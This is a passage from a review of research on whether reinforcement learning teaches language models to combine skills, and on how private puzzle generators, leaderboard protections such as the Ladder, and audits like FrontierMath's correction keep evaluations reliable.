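| Strings and Countdown | One- and two-function problems | 35% |
| Strings only | One- and two-function problems | Failed completely |

The test had 128 puzzles of each size, with 32 attempts at each puzzle. The 18-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but the benefit shrank quickly as the puzzles got larger. On four-number puzzles, the best model reached only about 6%.

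Yuan and colleagues conclude that combining skills is a "meta-skill" that transfers to any task whose primitive skills a model already has. Their evidence comes from one pair of tasks, string problems and Countdown, which is weak support for such a general claim. Countdown also requires search, while string problems only require following instructions in order. The string training may have taught the model to keep working after the first operation, a simpler habit that would help on both tasks.

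### Sequences of operations on data structures

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He and colleagues, studies longer combinations. Its tasks involve data structures, which are ways that programs store information. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from 0. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

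Yu He and colleagues describe each task by a dependency graph. Every point in the graph is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second step needs the first step's output. They distinguish three kinds of graph:

| Dependency graph | Task in the experiments | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | A series of insertions | Staying correct over many steps |
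| Multi-skill chain | Insertions and deletions in random order | Switching between operations |
| Branch-merge graph | Building a segment tree, which stores results for larger and larger stretches of a list | Finding and joining results from separate branches |

For each kind of graph, one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another trained on whole tasks. The chains covered five data structures, including arrays and heaps. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training used lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. Length means the size of the starting data for a single operation and the number of operations for a sequence.

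Training on single operations often improved performance on them, but it gave only marginal gains on chains of insertions and little or no gain on mixed chains. The mixed-chain result also held for an OLMo and a Llama model. On branch-merge tasks, accuracy quickly fell to near zero as length increased, even though the model was almost perfect at the separate operations. Training on whole tasks improved performance on those tasks and mostly maintained or improved performance on single operations. Accuracy still fell as tasks got longer, and it fell sharply on branch-merge tasks.

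A ten-operation sequence gives the model ten operations to carry out, so two copies trained for the same number of steps can get different amounts of practice. This could explain part of the advantage on chains, but it poorly explains the advantage on branch-merge tasks, where both copies had already nearly mastered the separate operations.

Practice on sequences helped much less when the test required a new skill. Accuracy improved only modestly on structures with several dimensions and on tasks disguised as everyday stories, such as scheduling clinic appointments.

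Yu He and colleagues also ran a small test of tool use, in which a model turns a user's request into calls to software functions. Training on requests that need one call did not carry over well to requests that need several, but training on several carried over to one. The multi-call requests come from the "parallel" sections of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where one call generally does not depend on another's result, so the test is better evidence about handling several calls than about passing results along a chain.

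### Compounding errors and unfamiliar states

Two causes could produce this asymmetry, according to the paper's theoretical analysis. Errors accumulate over a sequence, as described earlier for larger puzzles, and a sequence can also lead the model into states that single-operation training rarely or never contained. The analysis combines the two in one bound:

chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × ε.

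Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it trained on, and C measures how well those operations cover the sequence. Each situation that can arise has a ratio, which is its average frequency in a sequence that has gone correctly so far divided by its share of the single-operation training. C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a sequence has ten steps and the model makes a mistake on 0.1% of single operations. If the training contains every situation in the right proportions, C is 10, and the model fails at most 1% of sequences. If instead one situation makes up only 1% of the training but comes up once in every sequence, C rises to 100 and the limit rises to 10%. The model would reach that limit if all its mistakes fell on that situation, which it would then get wrong 10% of the time, even though its accuracy on single operations would still be 99.9%.

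The bound gives no guarantee for situations that never appear in training, even if the model has perfect accuracy on single operations. A series of 30 insertions produces a list of at least 30 items, but the single-operation training started from lists of at most ten. In a branch-merge task, the model may have several operations ready to carry out at once, which never happens in a single-operation problem.

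Good performance on sequences guarantees good performance on single operations that resemble the sequences' first steps, provided that a mistake in the first step always spoils the final answer. A model that solves 95% of such sequences must get at least 95% of the first steps right.

The bound limits failures but does not predict them. A model that had learned a fully general insertion procedure would handle a 30-item list without having practised on one. Yu He and colleagues scored mainly final answers, which don't show where a sequence went wrong, because asking for intermediate results had lowered accuracy in preliminary tests. In the string experiments, the models mostly misread or ignored the nesting. In those cases, they lacked practice in recognizing that there was more than one step to carry out.

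### Whether fine-tuning must include composed examples

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion than Yuan and colleagues. Their tasks use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping around after 10. Each problem relabels the numbers, so 7 might appear as e10. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number.

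A composed problem links several of these. In one example, with the labels omitted, multiplying an unknown number by 5 gives 5, so the number is 1. Adding that answer to a second unknown gives 1, so the second unknown is 0.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on these problems when the worked solutions had included two-part problems, but brought no improvement when the solutions had covered only the separate problem types. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to compose but does not teach composition from scratch. They describe their results as "in tension with" those of Yuan and colleagues.

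Another of their experiments had a similar result. A model that had only learned to work forwards through the operations scored 10.7% on problems with an unknown starting number. Reinforcement learning on those problems did not teach it to work backwards, and its score rose only to 11.0%. A model that had seen both forward and backward solutions improved from 47.0% to 95.7% across all problems after reinforcement learning, mainly by learning which method suited which problem.

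The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-function problems, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three or more parts. A low starting success rate could leave training with almost no successes to learn from. As an illustration, if a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at two-function problems, about 81% of groups of 16 attempts (the size Yuan and colleagues used) contain the mix of successes and failures that training needs. If it succeeds on 0.1% of attempts at three-part problems, fewer than 1% of groups of eight (the size in *Select and Improve*) do.

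Researchers could test this explanation by taking the model that never saw a composed solution and starting reinforcement learning with two-part problems. If the model improved, the obstacle was the jump in depth. If it did not, there would be much stronger reason to think that earlier training must include composed examples.

The string experiment also used a larger model (8 billion parameters against 1.5 billion) and far more training problems (50,000 against 1,024). Its model, Llama, had very probably seen composition written as nested function calls many times before, because such calls are common in computer code, though never with these functions.

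### When the model must already know the primitive skills

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the same issue in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using questions about invented people. The two skills are recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts in the prompt. A question that combines them might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall who the editor's partner is and what that partner does.

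The test covers three degrees of novelty: chains of relations that appeared in training, new chains of familiar relations, and chains containing a relation that never appeared in a training question. After supervised training alone, Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored as follows on the combined questions:

| Supervised training | Familiar chains | New chains | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
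| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training on the combined questions produced high scores on familiar chains but lower scores on unseen relations. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model memorized relation patterns.

Several starting models then underwent reinforcement learning with 12,800 combined questions. This training nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned both skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills failed to generalize well. So did models that had trained on a small share of the combined questions, even though they started from similar scores. The improved model also stayed ahead of its starting version with up to 512 attempts per question.

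This result supports Yuan and colleagues, because the successful model's supervised training included no combined questions. It also fits the explanation based on starting success, because the model answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning, which gave the training many successes to reinforce.

The "atomic" skills in the title can involve more than one step. Questions about either skill could require a chain of two to five facts, so the model had already trained on chaining facts before it saw a combined question. It only had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt within a chain.

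### Reinforcement learning on modules and on whole solutions

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused 24 of the string functions and added ten "routing mechanisms", which determine where each result goes. For example, the third step might receive only the first step's output, or the outputs of both earlier steps. A model has to learn both the functions and the routes.

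A model first received supervised training on worked three-step solutions, then 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single modules or three-step problems. It was then tested on new four-step problems.

| Training | Accuracy on new four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single modules | 14.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

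Single-module practice added 10 points here, although it had added almost nothing at this depth in the earlier string experiment. It probably helped this model because the model had already trained on three-step solutions. Once a model can combine functions to some extent, becoming more reliable at each one can raise its score on combinations.

Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning and then restored them in different ways. Practising the missing functions in isolation did not help much on deeper problems, but practising them within compositions did. In another comparison, the reinforcement learning always included every function, but the supervised stage before it either covered them all or left out four. Accuracy on new three-step problems after reinforcement learning was 55% with full coverage and 36% without it.

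The study supports the view that training on tasks that combine skills is more useful than training on each skill separately. It cannot show whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples, because its standard starting model had already been trained on solutions that combined them.

### Separating shape from length in Countdown

A combination can be new because it is longer or because its parts fit together differently. Park and colleagues separated these two cases using Countdown, where every solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers.

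The length test gave the models larger puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@32 was 94% on puzzles with four numbers, 68% with five and 41% with six.

To test new expression shapes, they removed every training puzzle built from the pattern A/B + C or its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The trained model still learned to solve such puzzles. The original model could write these expressions, but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on some combinations can produce others of the same size.

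A strict version of this test has to account for puzzles with several solutions. Suppose the held-out pattern is dividing one number by another and adding a third. The generator could still use 6 × (4 − 3) to build a puzzle with the numbers 6, 3 and 4 and the target 6. But 6/3 + 4 also solves it, and a verifier would reward that answer, so a model could practise the held-out pattern during training. The designer therefore has to remove the pattern from the generator and also exclude training puzzles that the pattern can solve.

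Shape also affected difficulty at a fixed length. The next table shows how often four-number answers were correct when the last operation was a division:

| Shape of the solution | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Larger part first | (A × B − C)/D | 77% | 83% |
| Larger part last | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to a "lookahead bottleneck". A model writes from left to right, so it must write that A is divided by something before it has written the complicated part. The difference in scores between the two unequal shapes fell from 16 points in the smaller model to three in the larger one, so this difficulty may matter much less for larger models.

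Ordinary Countdown generators can hide these differences. If a generator picks trees, operations and numbers at random, it can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so most of its puzzles will have easy, additive solutions. Park and colleagues chose the pattern first and then the numbers, which gave every pattern a similar share of the test.

### How far the studies agree

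The results look less contradictory when set out by what each model knew before reinforcement learning and what it practised during it.

| Study | Composed examples in the earlier task training | Problems used for reinforcement learning | Gain on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Single functions | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Two-function problems | Large, including greater depths |
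| Yu He and colleagues | No task training | Single operations | Little or none |
| Yu He and colleagues | No task training | Sequences | Large, including greater lengths |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | Combined questions | Large, if the model knew both skills |
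| Kong and colleagues | Three-step solutions | Single modules | Moderate |
| Kong and colleagues | Three-step solutions | Three-step problems | Large |
| Park and colleagues | No task training | Three- and four-number puzzles | Large, including new shapes |

Reinforcement learning on primitive skills alone never produced a large gain on composed problems when the model had seen no composed examples in earlier task training. *OMEGA* fits this pattern, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that its results were negative because nothing in the training rewarded combining skills. Every study that rewarded solving composed problems found large gains under at least one condition.

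The remaining disagreement is over whether reinforcement learning can build combinations from separately learned skills. Yuan et al. and Cheng et al. found that it could, while Krishnamurthy et al. found that it could not. The two positive studies used problems that their starting models could sometimes solve. This could plausibly explain the different results, but no study has varied initial success while keeping the task, model and depth fixed.

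Success also depends on the type of task. DELTA's model did well on combined bouncing-ball scenes after training on one complication at a time, probably because the programs it wrote did much of the combining. With a list of insertions or nested string functions, the model has to do the combining itself.

All these experiments used fairly small models (at most 8 billion parameters where the size is known), and nearly all used artificial tasks. They are useful for comparing training methods, but they are weak evidence about the limits of larger models, which have seen far more material that combines skills.

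### Depth after training on composed problems

A compositional split works only while developers train on the primitive skills alone, and the results above give them a strong reason not to.

*Composition-RL* shows how easily a developer can turn existing questions into composed ones. One of its examples labels the answer to a first problem, 7, as X. It then replaces the number 1 in a second problem with Y and adds the statement that Y is 6 less than X. The model must now solve the first problem to find Y, but the second problem keeps its original answer, so the verifier needs no changes. A set of 12,000 questions yields about 144 million ordered pairs.

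As Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share it solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps and then levelled off at about 75%. Joining the problems in pairs made them harder and therefore useful for training again.

The same model averaged 28.1% across six mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks after ordinary reinforcement learning and 31.4% after training on pairs of problems. The average reached 36.4% when training progressed from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three. Developers therefore have good reason to keep increasing the number of problems they chain together.

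Training on pairs also produced the large gain on chains of three mentioned earlier. That test measures whether a practised skill extends one level further. It is in effect a size split, with size measured by the number of linked problems, and it has the same weaknesses as other size splits. For the model that also trained on chains of three, the test would contain no chains longer than those in training.

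Cheng and colleagues found that training on just 50 combined questions significantly improved a model that already had both separate skills. An evaluator therefore cannot ignore a few such questions in a training set of many thousands, and the developer may not know they are there.

Two designs from these studies remain useful after a model has learned to combine skills. An evaluator can reserve some primitive skills, as Yuan and colleagues did, so that the model practises them only in isolation. Or the evaluator can reserve one shape of combination while keeping the depth fixed, as Park and colleagues did. A high score would then show that the model's ability to combine extends to skills it has never combined or to new structures. Neither design can show whether the model would have learned to combine skills without being trained to, and both depend on developers leaving the reserved combinations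 out of training.

### When software does the combining

A harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls its inputs, can also do some of the combining. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions scored near zero on three nested functions. A short program could read the nested expression, ask the model to apply one function at a time, starting with the innermost, and include each result in the next request. If the model kept its 90% accuracy on the intermediate strings, it would solve about 73% of these problems without further training.

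The title of *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) attributes compositional ability to the harness. A score obtained with a harness is evidence about the model and harness together, which may be all that a user of the complete system needs. To establish what the model learned from training, an evaluator should also test it without the harness and check whether the harness's designer had already seen the kind of combination in the test. For example, a program written to unpack nested functions will handle any depth of nesting, but it won't help with a branch-merge task unless someone has added code for that too.

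## Private generators and the limits of secrecy

Every held-out test described so far works only while developers leave the tested sizes, families or combinations out of training. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on their restraint can keep the generator private, which means withholding its seeds, settings, code or rules from model developers. Each choice leaves a developer with different ways to practise:

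| Withheld | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Generate unlimited practice puzzles with the public code and the same settings |
| Difficulty settings | Train on a range of levels wide enough to include the tested ones |
| Code | Write a new generator from the published rules |
| Rules | Train on many other families, some of which may turn out to be similar |

Secret seeds only stop a developer from preparing answers to the exact test puzzles, and even that protection can fail. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the code is public, a developer who has seen one test prompt could run the generator on each seed until it produced the same text. At a million puzzles per second across a computing cluster, the search would take at most 72 minutes. If the evaluator had used consecutive seeds, the developer could then regenerate the whole test. Using a long random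 seed for each puzzle prevents this.

Secret settings are easy to infer from a few prompts. For example, a list of 20 numbers in a sorting puzzle from *RLVE-Gym* suggests a level of about 20, and adaptive training may pass that level without anyone aiming for it. Secrecy is most useful for settings that change a puzzle's structure in ways a developer would not think to cover in training, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun.

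Keeping a generator's code secret can lead others to write their own version, as Liu and colleagues did when they rebuilt other groups' tasks for *SynLogic*. A rewritten Sudoku generator will probably build its grids differently from the private one, so a model trained on it cannot learn the private generator's quirks. A high score on the private generator is therefore better evidence of general skill at Sudoku, but the model may still have practised Sudoku extensively.

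Keeping a generator's rules secret protects the evaluation most, because no developer will have trained on that family of puzzles. The rules are also the hardest thing to keep secret, since the prompt usually has to explain them.

### ARC Prize's three levels of access

Benchmark developers often publish their puzzles but not the programs that generated them. Liu and colleagues could not get the code for some benchmarks of this kind. Reasoning tests that draw new puzzles from a wholly private generator are much harder to find in the public record. The best-documented hidden tests use problems that people wrote by hand.

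One of these is ARC-AGI, the series that Chollet began in 2019. Its first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the solver also has to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and divides the tasks by who may see them:

| Version | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks | Private tasks |
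|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | 55 |

The semi-private set is for models that run on their developers' own servers. The foundation has never published these tasks, but testing the models means sending them to commercial services, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges that this creates a risk of leakage. The foundation keeps the private set for its competition, where contestants submit their software to be run on machines with no internet connection. For ARC-AGI-2, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives the run-time limit as 12 hours, on either CPUs or four GPUs.

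A low score can reflect that computing limit as well as the model's ability. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, can generate about 21 million tokens in 12 hours on the four chips. One run covers both hidden sets, or about 340 test grids, so each grid gets about 62,000 tokens. The rules allow two attempts per grid, but 62,000 tokens is only enough for one long attempt. Models offered only through a company's own servers cannot take the private test at all, so the strictest secrecy is unavailable for many of the models that people most want to test.

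### When the tasks are secret but the format is familiar

Hiding the tasks did not keep models from becoming familiar with the type of task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that models can now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without seeing any private task, because the private tasks resemble the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer could do this:

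1. Ask a model to write new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions with a verifier.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat until the training set contains millions of tasks.

After enough rounds, most private tasks would be close to something in the training set. The foundation believes leading models have been trained this densely, by accident or by design.

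The ARC Prize Foundation's published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of digits, while people see the digits as colours under a fixed code in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model had evidently learned the code in training and recognized that it applied to these tasks.

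This is good evidence that the model knew ARC's format, but only weak evidence that it practised on generated lookalikes. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The evidence also does not suggest that any private task leaked. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much familiarity with ARC helped the models' scores.

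Some contestants have openly trained on generated ARC tasks. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, made heavy use of synthetic data and scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 16.53% for the runner-up. NVARC's system also trained on each test task's examples while solving it, so it is unclear from this result how much the generated tasks contributed.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It also tries to make every game different from the others. To check this, designers see whether one program that solves two games can be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If each solution took 200 lines, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the games are too similar. The designer of a private puzzle generator could use the same check to compare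 a new task family with those in public libraries.

Making the private set different from the public one makes overfitting harder to detect. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) cites the foundation's view that a system that has not overfitted should score similarly on public and hidden sets of matched difficulty. A large drop from the public set to the hidden one was therefore a warning sign of overfitting. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games are harder by design, so a drop no longer suggests overfitting.

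### Leaks through prompts and published samples

A private generator is less vulnerable than a fixed set of tasks in one respect, because an evaluator can easily generate a new puzzle to replace an exposed one. But each prompt also discloses the rules. A developer who kept the prompts from one evaluation could have an engineer or a language model write a matching generator. A single test on a company's servers can therefore leave only the original generator's code secret. A contract can forbid using the prompts this way, but the evaluator would have difficulty checking compliance.

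Evaluators also publish samples so that readers can judge what a test measures. One printed puzzle with its rules may be enough for someone to rewrite the generator. To limit this risk, the public games in ARC-AGI-3 cover only some of the mechanics in the private ones.

The foundation refuses to put public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying the moves of human players. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports near-perfect results from coding agents on the same 25 games. The agents never saw the names of the benchmark or the games, but two of the models came out after the games were public and could have recognized them from the screen. The paper therefore treats the results as evidence about the public set only.

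Hidden games can also expose strategies that people have fitted to the visible ones. The foundation hired researchers to write software for playing ARC-AGI-3, showed them only three games and then tested the software on the rest of the public set. Results were extremely uneven. In one comparison, using such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

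### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

Even if no puzzle leaks, each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a contestant who can submit many times can collect that information. Researchers call this problem adaptive data analysis because each submission can depend on the results of earlier ones.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied it in the setting of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants see the test questions and submit lists of answers, and Kaggle reports a score based on part of the hidden answer key. They describe a "boosting attack" that needs no knowledge of the subject. For yes/no questions, it works as follows:

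1. Submit many lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists kept.

A list that scored 50.6% matched slightly more than half of the hidden answers by luck, and the majority vote combines many of these small advantages. If 4,000 questions count towards the reported score, 1,000 random lists are enough to produce a combined list that scores about 61%, by a standard approximation. On any other questions, the combined list would still score about 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 scored questions and 8,000 others, and the result was likewise strongly inflated on the first group and at chance level on the second.

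If the organizer reports every score, the possible inflation grows in proportion to

√(k/n),

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of scored questions. Four times as many submissions therefore double the inflation. Limiting submissions helps, since ten random lists instead of 1,000 would raise the score to only about 51%.

Rounding scores gives limited protection. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which hides almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the rounding error is as large as 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Much coarser rounding would give most random lists the same score, but it would also hide real differences between good models.

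Their alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the best score so far is 70%. If the next submission scores 70.6%, the contestant still sees 70%, and if it scores 71.3%, the contestant sees 71%. A contestant running a boosting attack therefore usually learns only that a submission was not clearly better. The best score can also rise by a full point at most about 100 times, however many lists the contestant submits.

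With a suitable margin, the largest error in the reported best score is roughly proportional to

(log k / n)^(1/3).

Increasing the number of submissions from 1,000 to a million multiplies this bound by about 1.26, compared with about 32 for ordinary reporting. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n), so some leakage is unavoidable.

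A contestant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions as one. A large company can have several teams and many model versions, so an evaluator would have to count all their submissions together.

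In practice, repeated scoring may do much less harm than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method. Blum and Hardt suggest that contestants who use scores only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder.

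Developers of language models may test several versions and publish the best result. Suppose 20 versions would all score 50% in the long run, and a developer tests each on the same 120 tasks. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 58% or 59% by luck. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.

A private generator can draw new puzzles for every submission, which is a simpler defence than the Ladder. If the task family is large, developers then can't use earlier scores to infer the answers on the next test. But neither method hides which kinds of training help. A developer who learns that training on more grid puzzles raised the private score can add more, and the Ladder is designed to report such real improvements. After enough rounds, the score may still accurately measure skill at the private task family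 but lose much of its evaluation value, because the developer has been selecting models for that skill. The evaluator can slow this process by reporting fewer scores.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A company that pays for a test may also have access to it. FrontierMath is a mostly private set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A program marks the answers. Tiers 1–3 form the main set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

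According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owns them and has access to most of their solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and had not received it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

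To allow an independent check, Epoch AI withholds some material from OpenAI. By early 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two groups:

| Tier | Problems and solutions that OpenAI had | Held-out material |
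|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 (only the solutions held out) |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 (problems and solutions held out) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a sizeable advantage. In Tiers 1–3, the results are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, as did the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 50% of them and 18% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes GPT-5.2 Pro's result as no evidence of overfitting.

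The held-out problems in Tier 4 may have been easier. An evaluator could check by testing a rival company's model on both groups of problems, since that company had access to neither. If the rival's model also did better on the held-out group by a similar margin, the groups differed in difficulty. If its margin was much larger than that of OpenAI's model, access to the other group may have helped OpenAI's model.

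OpenAI's access to the problems does not show that it trained on them. Even without training on them, its researchers, unlike other developers, could study what skills the problems required.

### Faulty problems that outsiders could not see

Outsiders cannot check a private test's questions or verifier, and a single mistake in a generator can spoil every puzzle it makes. Another research group found the faults in *Enigmata*'s light-up verifier because it had the code, which it would not have had for a private generator.

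FrontierMath shows that a private test's estimated error rate can be far from the true rate. When the benchmark was first released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

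In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
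| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every model's score rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old test was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it understated how many of the problems they could solve.

It may also have misled people about the models' limits. The essay that gave the 7% estimate argued that the models of the time, even with repeated attempts, could solve at most about 70% of the problems. Some of the remaining 30% may have been impossible to get right because the answer key was wrong.

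With only 12 problems public, outsiders had little chance of finding these errors, though secrecy did not cause them and public benchmarks contain errors too. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but it owns the test and also competes on it, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

### Ways to check a test that stays secret

An evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the generator and verifier before testing begins. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the code from the hash, but any change to the code produces a different hash. When the evaluator later releases the code, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the code hasn't changed since before the test.

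The hashed file should also contain a long random string, because otherwise an outsider could discover a secret setting by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match. The evaluator could also commit in advance to drawing the seeds from a future public source of random numbers, such as a lottery result, so that no one could choose puzzles that favour a particular model. However, a matching hash doesn't show that the puzzles are free of mistakes. If Epoch AI had published a hash of the original FrontierMath, it would have matched the file even though some of the problems were faulty.

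Somebody independent has to look at the puzzles to find mistakes. A third party could hold the generator, run the tests and let outside reviewers inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The third party would need the right to do this without permission from a developer whose models it tests. Epoch AI did not have that right for the problems OpenAI owned.

A small sample would be enough for reviewers to detect a fault rate like FrontierMath's. With 42% of problems faulty, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time. Recognizing the faults is harder. Epoch AI's second reviewers drew a random sample but found a much lower rate, probably because they overlooked errors that the later review caught.

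Generated puzzles are easier to audit than research mathematics. A reviewer can write a separate solver, run it on thousands of puzzles and look for disagreements with the private verifier. This check would have exposed the light-up fault once the solver found a valid solution other than the stored one. The check would not catch an ambiguous prompt, because a program does not have to interpret the wording.

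Another remedy is for the evaluator to release the generator after retiring it. Outsiders can then check past results, particularly if the evaluator has kept every model's answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026 that show why saved answers are useful. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers, but another had a faulty question, so it had to rerun the models on a corrected version. It could not have done this for a model whose developer had since withdrawn it.

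Once a generator is released, developers can train models on it, so the next test needs different rules, not just new code for the old ones. An evaluator who replaces the test on a fixed schedule doesn't have to wait for proof of a leak. Running some of the same models on the old and new tests lets the evaluator compare results across the change.

An evaluator can change a generator's seeds with no effort and its settings with little, but a new task family needs a new generator, a verifier and a check that the puzzles are sound. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio, had ten people try each game, and accepted only games that at least two of them completed.

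## Signs that a model has practised on a generator

Even a private generator may resemble one that a developer has used for training, and outside evaluators usually cannot inspect the training data to check. The usual tools for finding leaked test questions help little. Evaluators can instead alter the puzzles, compare models, read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or ask the developer.

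### Why contamination detectors miss practice

The simplest detectors search training data for text that also appears in the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters. A newly generated Sudoku grid produces no match. The fixed wording of the prompt might match if training and test use the same template, but rewording the template would prevent this.

Some searches for overlap between training and test data also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-copies and similar content. The test texts include the rules of some cipher puzzles, so the check might detect a task family that appears in both sets. But outside evaluators can't run it because they don't have the training tasks.

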